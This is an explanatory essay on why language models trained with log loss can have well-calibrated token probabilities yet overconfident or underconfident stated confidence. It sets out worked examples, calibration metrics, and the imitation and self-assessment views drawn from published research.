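# Why calibrated next-token probabilities need not yield calibrated verbalized confidence

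## What log loss calibrates, and the ways to read a model's confidence

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and its probabilities on similar text are often calibrated, meaning that continuations it gives a probability of 0.7 come next about 70% of the time. Most users never see those probabilities. They see sentences, some of which express a degree of certainty, such as "I'm 95% sure" or "very likely". Researchers call this verbalized confidence, or stated confidence, and it can be far too high even when the model's underlying probabilities are good.

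Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney" instead of Canberra. At least three numbers could be read as the model's confidence (the values here are invented). The model might have given "Sydney" a probability of 0.3 as the next piece of text, which is the answer probability. If a researcher then shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true, the model might give the word "True" a probability of 0.5, a score known as P(True). If the user asks how sure it is, the model might write "95%". Which of these numbers does training make accurate?

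### Log loss and its optimum

Models handle text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In training, the model receives a stretch of real text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Log loss, also called cross-entropy, is a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.105 if that probability was 0.9, and 4.605 if it was 0.01. Training repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty over a passage.

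If a token follows a given context half the time, a model that predicts 0.5 has a log loss of 0.693 whether or not the token appears. A model that predicts 0.3 has a loss of 1.204 when the token appears and 0.357 when it doesn't, which averages 0.780. Predicting 0.7 also averages 0.780, and predicting 0.9 averages 1.204. In general, if the token follows with frequency *q*, the average loss for predicting *p* is −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Its slope is zero only at *p* = *q*, so the loss is lowest when the model predicts the true frequency.

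Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper loss. Contrary to a folk belief, minimising one does not always yield calibrated predictions. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a small counterexample. Two equally large groups of points lie on a line, one spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3, and the task is to predict which group a point belongs to. The correct probability that a point belongs to the second group is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, where the groups overlap, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps, so even the curve with the lowest log loss is miscalibrated.

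A model is calibrated if no relabelling of its probabilities would lower its loss. For example, if its 70% predictions come true only 60% of the time, replacing every 70% with 60% would lower the loss. Błasiok and colleagues give a heuristic argument that large neural networks come close to this condition, because a few extra layers could do the relabelling and training should already have made such a simple improvement.

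Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reach a similar conclusion using a derivative. They take all the strings to which the model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply their probabilities by a factor *s*, and renormalise. The slope of the loss at *s* = 1 equals, in size, the gap between the total probability the model gives those strings and their share of the training text. If there is a gap, some rescaling would lower the loss, so training has not yet minimised it.

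Log loss yields accurate frequencies for tokens in text like the training text, but only as far as the model can tell contexts apart. For example, if a token follows 90% of the time in one kind of context and 10% of the time in another, equally common kind, and the model can't distinguish them, its best prediction is 0.5 in both, which is calibrated but not very useful.

Log loss rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training text, whether or not the text is true. If a fifth of the passages that reach the words "the capital of Australia is" continue with "Sydney", the best prediction for "Sydney" is 0.2, even though the capital is Canberra. Correcting the training text would help with this error but would not remove the problem, as Kalai and Vempala showed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). For example, a model can learn that a date follows "was born on"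 without having any way to work out an obscure person's birthday. The calibrated prediction then spreads the probability evenly over 365 days, 364 of which are wrong. On this analysis, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model (one trained only to predict text) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" would avoid all these errors, but it would predict text very badly.

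In some texts, the probability that a token comes next is close to the probability that it is correct. For example, in an exam printed with its answer key, the letter after "Answer:" is nearly always right, so an accurate probability that "B" comes next is also an accurate probability that B is correct. Much of the evidence that language models are calibrated comes from questions in this format, and people can easily overgeneralize it to settings where the two probabilities differ.

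### Calibration error and ranking

For confidence in answers, calibration means that of all the answers with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* are right. No dataset contains enough answers at exactly 0.73 to check this directly, so researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, averaged over the bins with each bin weighted by its number of answers:

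ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) · |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* is the total. Say a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of those (75%) are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 22 (55%) are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is also a proper loss, and it depends on both calibration and how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only this separation, as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random confidence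 scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

These measures can disagree completely. The first row below is the example worked through above. In the other two rows, half of the answers are right.

| Confidence scores | ECE (ten equal-width bins) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for 60 answers (45 right), 0.6 for 40 answers (22 right) | 0.11 | 0.226 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 for every right answer, 0.95 for every wrong one | 0.47 | 0.451 | 1 |
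| 0.5 for every answer | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The model that gives 0.99 to its right answers and 0.95 to its wrong ones is badly overconfident, but a user can still keep the 0.99s and discard the 0.95s, and relabelling the two scores would fix the calibration. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model that always gives 0.5 and is right half the time has a perfect ECE, yet no relabelling can make its scores useful, because every answer gets the same one. A claim that one kind of confidence is "better" than another therefore needs to specify a metric. For the same reason, many studies report results after temperature scaling, which fits a single number on labelled data and uses it to make all the probabilities more or less extreme.

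ECE comes in several versions. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) puts the same number of predictions in each bin and, on multiple-choice questions, counts only the model's top choice. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses bins of equal width and scores all four options of each question, so only a quarter of the scored answers are right. A model that gave every option 100% confidence would therefore have an ECE of 0.75. Models with the same ECE in different papers need not be equally well calibrated.

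### How researchers obtain each score

The answer probability is simplest to compute when the answer is a single token. Kadavath and colleagues list the options with letters, end the prompt with "Answer:", and read off the probability of each letter. For a longer answer, the probability of the whole string is the product of its token probabilities, which shrinks as tokens are added. Five tokens at 0.8 each give 0.33. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which gives 0.8 for that answer and makes the score independent of length. However, that 0.8 is no longer the probability of any particular event, while calculating ECE with it assumes it is the probability of being right. The score also depends on the text before the answer. "Sydney" has a different token probability after the bare question than after a prompt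 that also requests a confidence level.

Confidence is harder to read from a long worked solution, because no single token's probability reflects the uncertainty in the answer. For mathematical reasoning, *On Calibration of Modern Language Models* compares confidence scores computed from the original solution's token probabilities with scores that require further runs of the model.

Researchers can also estimate an answer's probability by asking a model the same question repeatedly and measuring how often its answers agree. This method doesn't require token probabilities, which many companies don't release. Tian and colleagues drew ten samples per question, used a language model to decide which answers meant the same thing, and took the most common answer's share of the samples as the estimate. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew fifty samples per question in *Trained on Tokens,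 Calibrated on Concepts*.

P(True) comes from Kadavath and colleagues. Their prompt repeats the question, gives a proposed answer, and asks "Is the proposed answer: (A) True (B) False". The score is the probability of the option marked True. It is still a next-token probability, but the token is a verdict on the proposed answer rather than the answer itself. Researchers can use the model's own answer or supply any other, including one they know to be wrong.

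Researchers get a stated confidence by asking the model for a number. In their basic prompt, Tian and colleagues ask the model to give, in one reply, its best guess and the probability that the guess is correct. In a two-stage version, they ask for the probability only after the model has answered. The researchers then use the stated number directly as the model's confidence.

Much of the confusion about stated confidence comes from mixing up the probability a model writes with the probability it assigns to the tokens it writes. When the model writes "95" as its confidence in an answer, it has also given the token "95" a probability, say 0.4, against 0.3 for "90". Log loss pushes the 0.4 toward the frequency with which "95" follows in text of this kind, but it does not compare the 95 with how often such answers are right. The argument that stated confidence imitates authors starts from this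 fact. The glossary in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) accordingly keeps a probability printed as text apart from all the token-based quantities, as "a separate observable channel".

A stated phrase needs one more step, since nobody can compute an ECE from "very likely". Someone has to assign numbers to the words:

- Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues offer the model seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high", and space them evenly from 0 to 1.
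- Tian and colleagues take their values from a survey in which 123 people gave numbers for such expressions. They also try a version that replaces each phrase's value with the accuracy of the answers that carried it, measured on a separate set of questions.
- *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) puts the question to the models themselves and asks for an integer from 0 to 100 for each word. The prompt spells out which end of the scale means "will happen", because in preliminary tests some models had turned the scale upside down.

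Some apparent overconfidence in words comes from how the phrases are converted to numbers. With evenly spaced values, "very high" counts as 1.0, so a model that is right 95% of the time when it uses the phrase still shows a gap of 0.05.

### Why paraphrases split the probability of a claim

In the example of the capital of Australia, the model might assign these probabilities to complete replies: "Sydney" 0.30, "Canberra" 0.28, "It's Canberra" 0.14, "The capital of Australia is Canberra" 0.12, "It's Sydney" 0.05, and 0.11 to everything else. The most probable reply is "Sydney", but the most probable claim is that the capital is Canberra, because the replies that say so total 0.54, against 0.35 for Sydney. A researcher who measures the model's confidence in Canberra by the probability of the string "Canberra" alone gets 0.28, about half of the 0.54.

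Holtzman, West and colleagues gave this problem its usual name in *Surface Form Competition* (2021). Because probabilities sum to one, valid wordings of the same answer compete for probability. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) adds a test for multiple-choice questions. If the probability on strings outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two options, the competition cannot change which option wins. Here, with "Sydney" and "Canberra" as the listed options, the gap is 0.02 and the outside probability is 0.42, so the competition can change which option wins.

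Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) argue in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that token probabilities describe uncertainty over ways of expressing a claim, whereas a person who calls a vaccine likely to work is expressing confidence about the vaccine itself. Adding up the probabilities of all the paraphrases is feasible when the answer is a capital city, but a complicated claim has a vast set of paraphrases with no clear boundary. Some strings can't be assigned to an event at all. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) raises the question of which event a reply such as "probably heads" should count toward when the possible events are heads and tails.

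Lettered options avoid the problem because each answer has exactly one token. P(True) and stated confidence also avoid it, at least for the answer itself, because the researcher asks about one fixed wording. For open questions, the standard remedy is to sample many replies and merge those that mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) groups two replies when each implies the other, then adds the probabilities within each group.

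Log loss does not automatically calibrate these merged probabilities as well, because it is computed on tokens, not groups. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that confidence in a group of answers is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of the form "whenever the top group has 70%, lower the probability of all its strings" would reduce the loss. But to make such an adjustment token by token, the model needs some estimate, before it writes anything, of how its replies would divide among the groups. They therefore conjecture that log loss calibrates confidence in an answer's meaning when that estimate is easy to learn, as it should be for a question about a capital city, but may not when the answer emerges only after a long chain of reasoning.

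### Base and tuned models

The points so far about log loss apply to base models, which developers train only to predict text. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so researchers usually get answers from it by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. The assistants people use are tuned models, which developers make by training a base model further, commonly in two steps. They first fit the model to example replies, which still uses log loss, and then train it to produce replies that earn a high reward, often one based on human preferences. The second step no longer ties the model's probabilities to frequencies. Suppose a model's calibrated probabilities are 0.6 for Canberra and 0.4 for Sydney, and a right answer earns one point. Answering in those proportions earns 0.52 points on average, while always answering "Canberra" earns 0.6. The reward therefore pushes the model to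 answer "Canberra" with probability 1, although the calibrated probability is 0.6. Nakkiran and colleagues accordingly see no reason in their theory to expect calibration after such training, though the theory doesn't rule it out.

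## The argument that stated confidence imitates authors

A base model learns confidence phrases as it learns everything else, by predicting its training text. According to the imitation view, its stated confidence therefore reflects how the people who wrote that text express confidence and need not match how often the model's own answers are right.

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) write in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that "the model has learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right". Their position paper argues for a different kind of model, and all three list an affiliation with a company, Duo Dimensio, so the paper is more useful as a statement of this view than as evidence for it. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), reports a similar conclusion from a study of how phrases such as "I'm sure" and "Wikipedia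 says" affect a model's confidence, though the argument doesn't depend on either paper.

### The loss on a confidence phrase

Take a piece of text with three parts: a question *x*, an answer *a* and a confidence phrase *c*. The log loss on the answer and the phrase together is

loss = −ln *M*(*a* | *x*) − ln *M*(*c* | *x*, *a*)

where *M*(*a* | *x*) is the probability the model gives the answer after the question, and *M*(*c* | *x*, *a*) is the probability it gives the phrase after both. The second term is lowest on average when *M*(*c* | *x*, *a*) equals the share of authors who write that phrase after that question and that answer. Neither term depends on whether the answer is true. If authors who name Sydney as the capital of Australia write "certain" as often as authors who name Canberra, the best prediction for "certain" is the same after both.

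Log loss still indirectly rewards a model for working out whether an answer is right, because this helps it predict what the author will write next. Suppose authors are right 60% of the time, and write "certain" after 80% of their right answers and 40% of their wrong ones. A model that can't tell right answers from wrong ones should give "certain" a probability of 0.64 after every answer, for an average loss of 0.653. If it can tell them apart, it should predict 0.8 after right answers and 0.4 after wrong ones, which lowers the average loss to 0.569. But even when the model has correctly identified an answer as wrong, its best prediction for "certain" is 0.4, because that is how often authors write it after wrong answers.

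The other step in the argument is that, during pre-training, every confidence phrase the model learns to predict follows an author's answer. The model predicts each token, is penalized, and then continues from the token the author wrote, whatever it had predicted. As a commenter on Beth Barnes's post *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs* put it, in this kind of training "the model isn't consuming its own outputs". (Some authors are earlier language models whose output ended up on the web, but the loss still compares the prediction with what the earlier model wrote.) When a user asks a question, the answer comes from the model, which may be right much more or much less often than the authors were.

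### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, the training text contains 1,000 questions about obscure dates, such as the day a small railway station opened. The authors looked up each date before writing it down, so they are always right. They write "certain" after 800 of the dates and "I think" after the other 200, with no pattern that a model could pick up.

The model cannot look anything up. For each station, it gives one date a probability of 0.3 and spreads the other 0.7 thinly over many others. The model's top date matches the authors' date in 300 of the 1,000 cases, so the 0.3 is calibrated. After the authors' dates, the model gives "certain" a probability of 0.8, and "certain" follows 800 times, so the 0.8 is calibrated too.

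Now users ask the model the same 1,000 questions. It answers each with its top date and then samples a confidence phrase:

| Phrase the model writes | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "certain" (800 answers) | 240 | 560 | 30% |
| "I think" (200 answers) | 60 | 140 | 30% |

The authors were right every time they wrote "certain", but the model is right 30% of the time when it writes the same word. The phrase doesn't help to rank the answers either, since answers with "I think" are right just as often. If the model always wrote its most probable phrase instead of sampling one, it would write "certain" after all 1,000 dates, including the 700 that are wrong.

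More training on the same text would not help. If the model lowered its probability for "certain" to 0.3 to match its own accuracy, its average loss on the phrase would rise from 0.500 to 1.035, because the authors write "certain" 80% of the time. Training would push the probability back up to 0.8.

The example assumes that the model carries the 0.8 over to its own dates, right or wrong. These authors never wrote a wrong date, so the training text has no phrases that follow one, and log loss doesn't determine what the model should predict there. The assumption is reasonable for a model that can't tell its right dates from its wrong ones. A model that could recognise its own wrong dates might behave differently after them, but the loss on these texts would not favour "I think" over "certain".

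### When a model treats its own answer as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) analysed the same kind of failure before researchers had applied the analysis to stated confidence. In its smallest example, an expert faces two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was in it, without seeing what the expert knew. It correctly assigns probability 0.5 to the expert opening each box and, once the expert has opened one, probability 1 to finding a prize in it.

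If the model then chooses a box itself, it picks one at random and still predicts a prize with probability 1, but half the time it finds the frog. The expert's choice was good evidence of where the prize was, and the model treats its own choice as the same evidence. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. They argue that a model should treat its own choice as an intervention, meaning a choice made without the expert's knowledge, which therefore reveals nothing about the location of the prize. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" marks an intervention:

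*P*(prize | box 1) = 1, but *P*(prize | do(box 1)) = 0.5

The railway dates have the same structure, with a date in place of the box and a confidence phrase in place of the prediction, so the correction can be extended to them, though Ortega and colleagues don't do this. Suppose an author who knew the real date would write "certain" after it 80% of the time, and never after a wrong date. The model's top date has a 0.3 chance of being right, so the corrected probability of "certain" is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The model would write "certain" about 240 times in 1,000 instead of 800. But it still can't tell which dates are right, so only 72 of those 240 dates, or 30%, would be right. The corrected model's uncertainty shows up in the token probability of "certain", which users don't see. For its words to be calibrated, the model would have to write something like "30% sure" after every date, and no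 author in this example ever wrote that.

Errors of this kind can build up when a model makes many choices in a row. Ortega and colleagues simulated an expert who plays five slot machines and picks the best one 60% of the time, then had a model imitate the expert for twenty rounds. When the model treated its own past choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs. These runs illustrate the effect, but there are too few of them to measure its size.

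Ortega and colleagues extend the analysis to language models, where the user's words and the model's own words enter the context in the same form. They expect the effect to be small when the context reveals most of what the expert knew, and large when the context is ambiguous. So an imitated confidence phrase should do little harm on well-known facts, where the model gives the same answer as the authors, and the most harm on obscure ones.

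As a remedy, they propose letting the model act during training and having an expert who knows the hidden facts show the right action at each point. They say that doing this with only recorded demonstrations is an open problem, and ordinary training text consists of recorded demonstrations. The text doesn't show what a railway historian would have written after seeing the model's wrong date.

### When authors know more or less than the model

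Leo Gao's *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021) makes the argument more generally. Behaviour cloning means training a system to reproduce what human demonstrators did, and Gao treats GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a large-scale case. If the demonstrators have information the system lacks, a system that imitates them will guess that information and act as confidently as if it had observed it. If the system has more information than the demonstrators, it will still imitate their hesitation. Gao gives the example of a system that can use a calculator for a small penalty. If it imitates how often people use the calculator, it will use it too rarely when it is worse than they are at mental arithmetic and too often when it is better. Gao expected the problem to persist in systems that outperform people, because the training objective gives them no incentive to become calibrated.

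Lin and colleagues applied the point to stated confidence in 2022. They wrote that a model should be calibrated about its own uncertainty, "which differs from human uncertainty". GPT-3 did better than most people on a computer security quiz and much worse on questions such as 2 × 3 × 7. If it copied people's confidence, it would be underconfident about computer security and overconfident about arithmetic. Lin and colleagues concluded that models would probably need further training before their stated confidence was calibrated.

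A model can be underconfident even if it learned everything it knows from the hesitant authors. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that many authors answer each of 1,000 questions from memory, and that 60% of them get each question right. Whether they are right or wrong, they write "not sure" 90% of the time. A model that matches these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and "not sure" a probability of 0.9. If it always gives its most probable answer, it is right on all 1,000 questions, because the right answer is always the most common one. It still writes "not sure" on about 900 of them.

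### Perfect imitation

One might hope that a good enough model of the training text would have calibrated stated confidence. Suppose a model matched the authors' probabilities for answers and phrases exactly, on every question. Suppose also that users asked questions in the same proportions as the training text, and that the model sampled its replies from its probabilities without any adjustment. It would then produce every combination of question, answer and phrase exactly as often as the authors do. Among its answers with a given phrase *c*, the share that are right would be

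share right = Σ *P*(*x*) *P*(*a*, *c* | *x*) *r*(*x*, *a*) / Σ *P*(*x*) *P*(*a*, *c* | *x*)

Both sums run over all questions and answers, *P* stands for frequencies in the authors' text, and *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Every quantity in the formula describes the authors, so a model that imitates them perfectly has the same calibration they do. If authors who write "90% sure" are right 70% of the time, the model is also right 70% of the time when it writes "90% sure".

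The model in the railway example is far from this limit. Its token probabilities are calibrated on average over the 1,000 stations, which is a much weaker condition than matching the authors on every station. To match them, it would have to give the right date each time.

The calibration of a model's stated confidence also depends on how the model chooses its replies. In the example of the hesitant authors, a model that sampled its answers would be right on 600 of the 1,000 questions, and 60% of its "not sure" answers would be right, so its stated confidence would match the authors' calibration. If the same model always picked its top answer, it would be right every time, and its stated confidence would be far too low even though its probabilities were identical.

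Coming close to the limit doesn't guarantee similar behaviour either. Ryan Greenblatt (2023), in *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, agrees that a model with the lowest possible loss would generate text with the same distribution as the training data, but shows how badly a slightly worse model could do. If a model always gave a 1% probability to an added token that never occurs in the training text, its loss would rise by only about 0.01 per token. Yet the added token would almost certainly appear if the model generated 1,000 tokens (with probability 0.99996), and the training loss doesn't constrain what the model writes after it. Real models have no such token, but they do write things that no author in the training text would have written at that point, such as a wrong date for a railway station, and a low loss on the authors' text does little to constrain what the models write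 next.

Lin and colleagues noted that a model could be calibrated "by simply imitating a calibrated individual", without sharing that person's beliefs. This works only if the model copies the person's answers along with their confidence. If a historian is rightly 95% sure of a date, and the model copies the 95% but gives its own date, which has a 30% chance of being right, the result is badly calibrated. Lin and colleagues raised the possibility because it bears on honesty. If a model could be calibrated by imitation, good calibration alone would not prove that its stated confidence reports anything about its internal state.

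### Whether the argument needs simulated people

In *You’re not a simulation, ’cause you’re hallucinating*, Stuart Armstrong (2023) objected to some researchers' description of language models as simulators, which continue a text as the character implied by the prompt, such as an expert, would. He argued that this view makes the wrong prediction about made-up answers. He asked ChatGPT to review films that don't exist in the voices of fictional characters known for their truthfulness. A simulated truthful character should admit to not knowing the film, but ChatGPT wrote the reviews.

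Armstrong thinks next-token prediction explains this better. When someone asks online about a film, people who haven't seen it mostly don't reply, and few people ask about films that don't exist. The training text therefore contains many answers and few admissions of ignorance. Suppose 1,000 people read a question. The 50 who know the answer all reply with it, and 5 of the other 950 reply that they don't know. About 91% of the replies then contain an answer, although only 5% of the readers knew it.

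Commenters on the post replied that the simulator picture can account for the same behaviour. The model could be simulating a skewed sample of people who do have an answer, or a truthful character in a world where the film exists. These replies seem fair, but the commenters chose which people and which world the model was simulating after seeing the reviews, and the explanation relies mostly on facts about who replies online. Barnes similarly recommends in her post thinking about exactly what is in the training data.

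The imitation argument works without the simulator picture. It depends only on how often confidence phrases follow questions and answers in the training text, and on the model's answers differing from the authors'. Armstrong's objection supports the argument. His selection effect is that people who reply to a question tend to know more than those who could have replied, which is a reason to expect "certain" to be common in the training text. Greenblatt also prefers to speak of prediction, since a model's next-token probabilities reflect many possible authors at once. He tried a model on a news item that begins with the American senator John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub. The model was about 90% confident that the item came from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, but presumably could not identify which of the paper's writers wrote it. The prediction for a confidence phrase is likewise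 an average over everyone who might have written the text so far. If half of the plausible authors write "certain" 90% of the time and the other half write it 50% of the time, the best prediction is a 70% probability of "certain".

Barnes also points to a limit of the argument. She discusses models that answer questions about a blog post when the prompt contains only its title, which she thinks happens partly because many training documents have text missing. She thinks a model could be trained to distinguish inventing the post's content from reading it, because it does quite different things internally when it makes up a quotation and when it copies one. Someone had told her this would be impossible, since the model simulates someone with the text in front of them either way. If she is right, a model may contain information about the reliability of its own answers that training on authors'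 text gave it no reason to put into words.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that models learn to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, an assistant's stated confidence would be the confidence the Assistant character would express. The evidence that a model predicts its own character is mixed. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, on synthetic documents claiming that "Qwen3" believes something false. The model then acted on harmless false beliefs to a moderate degree, and much less on beliefs that would hurt the user. When the claim appeared only in the prompt, the model didn't act on the belief at all.

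The imitation argument applies to part of this later training whether or not the character account is right. The first step still uses log loss, so the people who write the example replies become a new set of authors for the model to imitate. If they look up facts that the base model never learned and state them confidently, the model learns to sound confident when it lacks the facts. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model's made-up answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the replies paired with unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. If the same holds for confidence phrases, a fairly small set of examples could strongly influence how sure an assistant sounds about things it doesn't know.

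### What the imitation view predicts

The predictions below are derivations from the argument, with invented numbers, rather than results from a published paper.

Stated confidence should rank answers somewhat better than chance, because authors hedge more on hard questions and many questions that are hard for people are also hard for models. Suppose that the authors write "certain" after 90% of their answers to easy questions and 60% of their answers to hard ones. A model copies these rates, and its own answers are right on 80% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones:

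| Questions | "certain" | Of these, right | Hedged | Of these, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 easy | 450 | 360 | 50 | 40 |
| 500 hard | 300 | 60 | 200 | 40 |
| All 1,000 | 750 | 420 (56%) | 250 | 80 (32%) |

The AUROC is 0.59, so the phrases carry some information about which answers are right, but all of it comes from the difficulty of the questions. The model's "certain" answers and its hedged answers are both right 80% of the time on easy questions and 20% of the time on hard ones. Higher expressed confidence in right answers than in wrong ones is therefore weak evidence of self-assessment unless researchers also account for difficulty. Even with difficulty accounted for, a model might be using an internal estimate of correctness to predict what authors would write, since log loss can reward that.

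If a model's stated confidence imitates that of authors, it should usually be too high or too low, depending on the subject. The model should be overconfident where authors were right more often than it is, and underconfident where it is right more often than they were. General overconfidence fits this view only if the people who wrote confident text mostly knew more than the model or were overconfident themselves. Overconfidence that comes from authors knowing more should shrink as models improve and authors don't, even if no one trains the models to be calibrated.

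The model's stated confidence should also depend on who seems to be writing. If a prompt reads like an encyclopedia page, the model should express more confidence in an answer than if the prompt reads like a forum post by a nervous student, even when the answer and its chance of being right stay the same.

P(True) should do better than stated confidence wherever the training text labels answers as true or false. Marked exams, quizzes with answer keys and fact-checks all contain wrong answers labelled as wrong. In such text, log loss pushes the probability of "True" toward how often answers of that kind are true. For example, if 30% of the proposed dates that the model finds as plausible as its own top date are labelled "True", the best prediction is 0.3. The model's own dates are also right 30% of the time in the railway example. Researchers read this 0.3 directly from the model's probabilities.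 If they asked it to write "True" or "False" instead, it might write "False" every time, which would not show them the 0.3.

P(True) could still be wrong for similar reasons. If quiz writers make half of their statements true, the label "True" will be correct for half of them, but the model's own answers may be correct more or less often. The model may also be worse at identifying its own mistakes than a quiz writer's wrong options, because its mistakes are answers it generated as plausible. Lin and colleagues avoided both problems in one of their training methods. They used log loss, as in pre-training, to train GPT-3 to predict "True" or "False" after its own answers to arithmetic questions, depending on whether each answer was correct.

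## Two rival views: stated confidence as self-assessment, and as the right thing to ask for

On the imitation view, there is no particular reason why learning to predict human text would make a base model accurate about its own answers. Some researchers instead hold a self-assessment view, on which a model forms an internal estimate of whether its answer is right as it answers, and its stated confidence draws on that estimate. Defenders of the explicit-report view accept that models often state poor numbers, but they think a stated number is still the right thing to ask for, because token probabilities don't measure whether an answer is right.

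### The case for self-assessment

The argument starts from the calibration of token probabilities. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a model trained to maximise log probability "ends up being very calibrated". Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.9 on one question and 0.3 on another, and both are accurate. The network computes these probabilities from its activations, the numbers its layers produce for each token, so the activations must differ between the two questions.

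Those activations remain available after the model has answered. Most language models are transformers, which process each token using the activations they computed for earlier ones. When the model writes "I'm fairly sure", it can use much of what it computed while answering. The exact probability doesn't carry over, because the model receives only the chosen token as input, not its probability, and no layer follows the final one to use its output when processing later tokens. But the model can still use the outputs of earlier layers, which contain most of what determined the probability.

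Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, conclude that a model could in principle report its own uncertainty accurately. If its internal confidence in an answer is 0.6, it only has to detect that value and put it into words. It doesn't need to know whether answers it gives with that confidence are right 60% of the time. Reporting its confidence requires only information the model already has, whereas avoiding every mistake would require knowledge of the world that it may lack.

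Training can also reward a model for using this information. Suppose again that authors write "certain" after 80% of their right answers and 40% of their wrong ones. A model usually can't be sure whether an author's answer is right, but it can estimate the chance. After an answer it considers 90% likely to be right, the best probability for it to give "certain" is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76. After an answer it considers 30% likely to be right, the best probability is 0.52. If the model treats its own answers the same way, it will write "certain" more often after those more likely to be right.

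In this example, both views are partly correct. The estimate comes from the model, but the authors' habits determine how the model words it. The model's stated confidence would therefore rank answers better than chance but be badly calibrated.

A perfect report of a model's internal confidence would also be only as informative as that confidence. Yona, Geva and Matias reviewed published results and found that confidence scores for factual questions mostly have an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. They therefore recommend that models hedge doubtful answers rather than withhold them. Some errors would remain for which the model had no internal sign of uncertainty. They call these errors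 "honest mistakes".

### First-order and second-order confidence

Neuroscientists have a similar debate about where people's confidence comes from. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, compare several mathematical models of a task in which a person says whether a stimulus is moving left (−1) or right (1). The person's brain receives a noisy signal *X*, drawn from a normal distribution centred on the true direction, and the person answers "right" if *X* is above zero.

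First-order confidence is a readout of the signal that chose the answer. If both directions are equally likely and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the chance that the answer is right is

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|*X*|))

A signal of 1 gives a confidence of 0.88, and a signal of 0.05 gives 0.52. Confidence can't fall below 0.5, because a signal that favoured the other direction would have changed the answer. A person with only first-order confidence could be unsure but never conclude that they had just made a mistake. Yet people quickly notice many of their own errors in simple laboratory tasks.

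Second-order confidence is a separate evaluation of the answer. In Fleming and Daw's version, one noisy signal determines the person's answer, and the person judges that answer by combining it with a second noisy signal, much as they would judge someone else's answer. Suppose the two signals are equally noisy and their noise is independent. If the person answered "right" and the second signal is −1.5, which favours left, their confidence should be 0.21, meaning they have probably made a mistake. If the second signal is 0, which favours neither direction, their confidence should be 0.84, because the answer reflects the first signal, which picks the correct direction 84% of the time.

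This calculation requires the person to know how reliable their choices are. Fleming and Daw show that mistaken beliefs about the noise can by themselves cause overconfidence or underconfidence. Someone who wrongly believed that their choices were right 99% of the time would have a confidence of 0.99 in the last case instead of 0.84. A language model that learned from authors who looked up their facts could make the same mistake. It could evaluate its answer separately but base its confidence on the authors' reliability instead of its own. Evidence of second-order confidence in a model would therefore not refute the imitation view.

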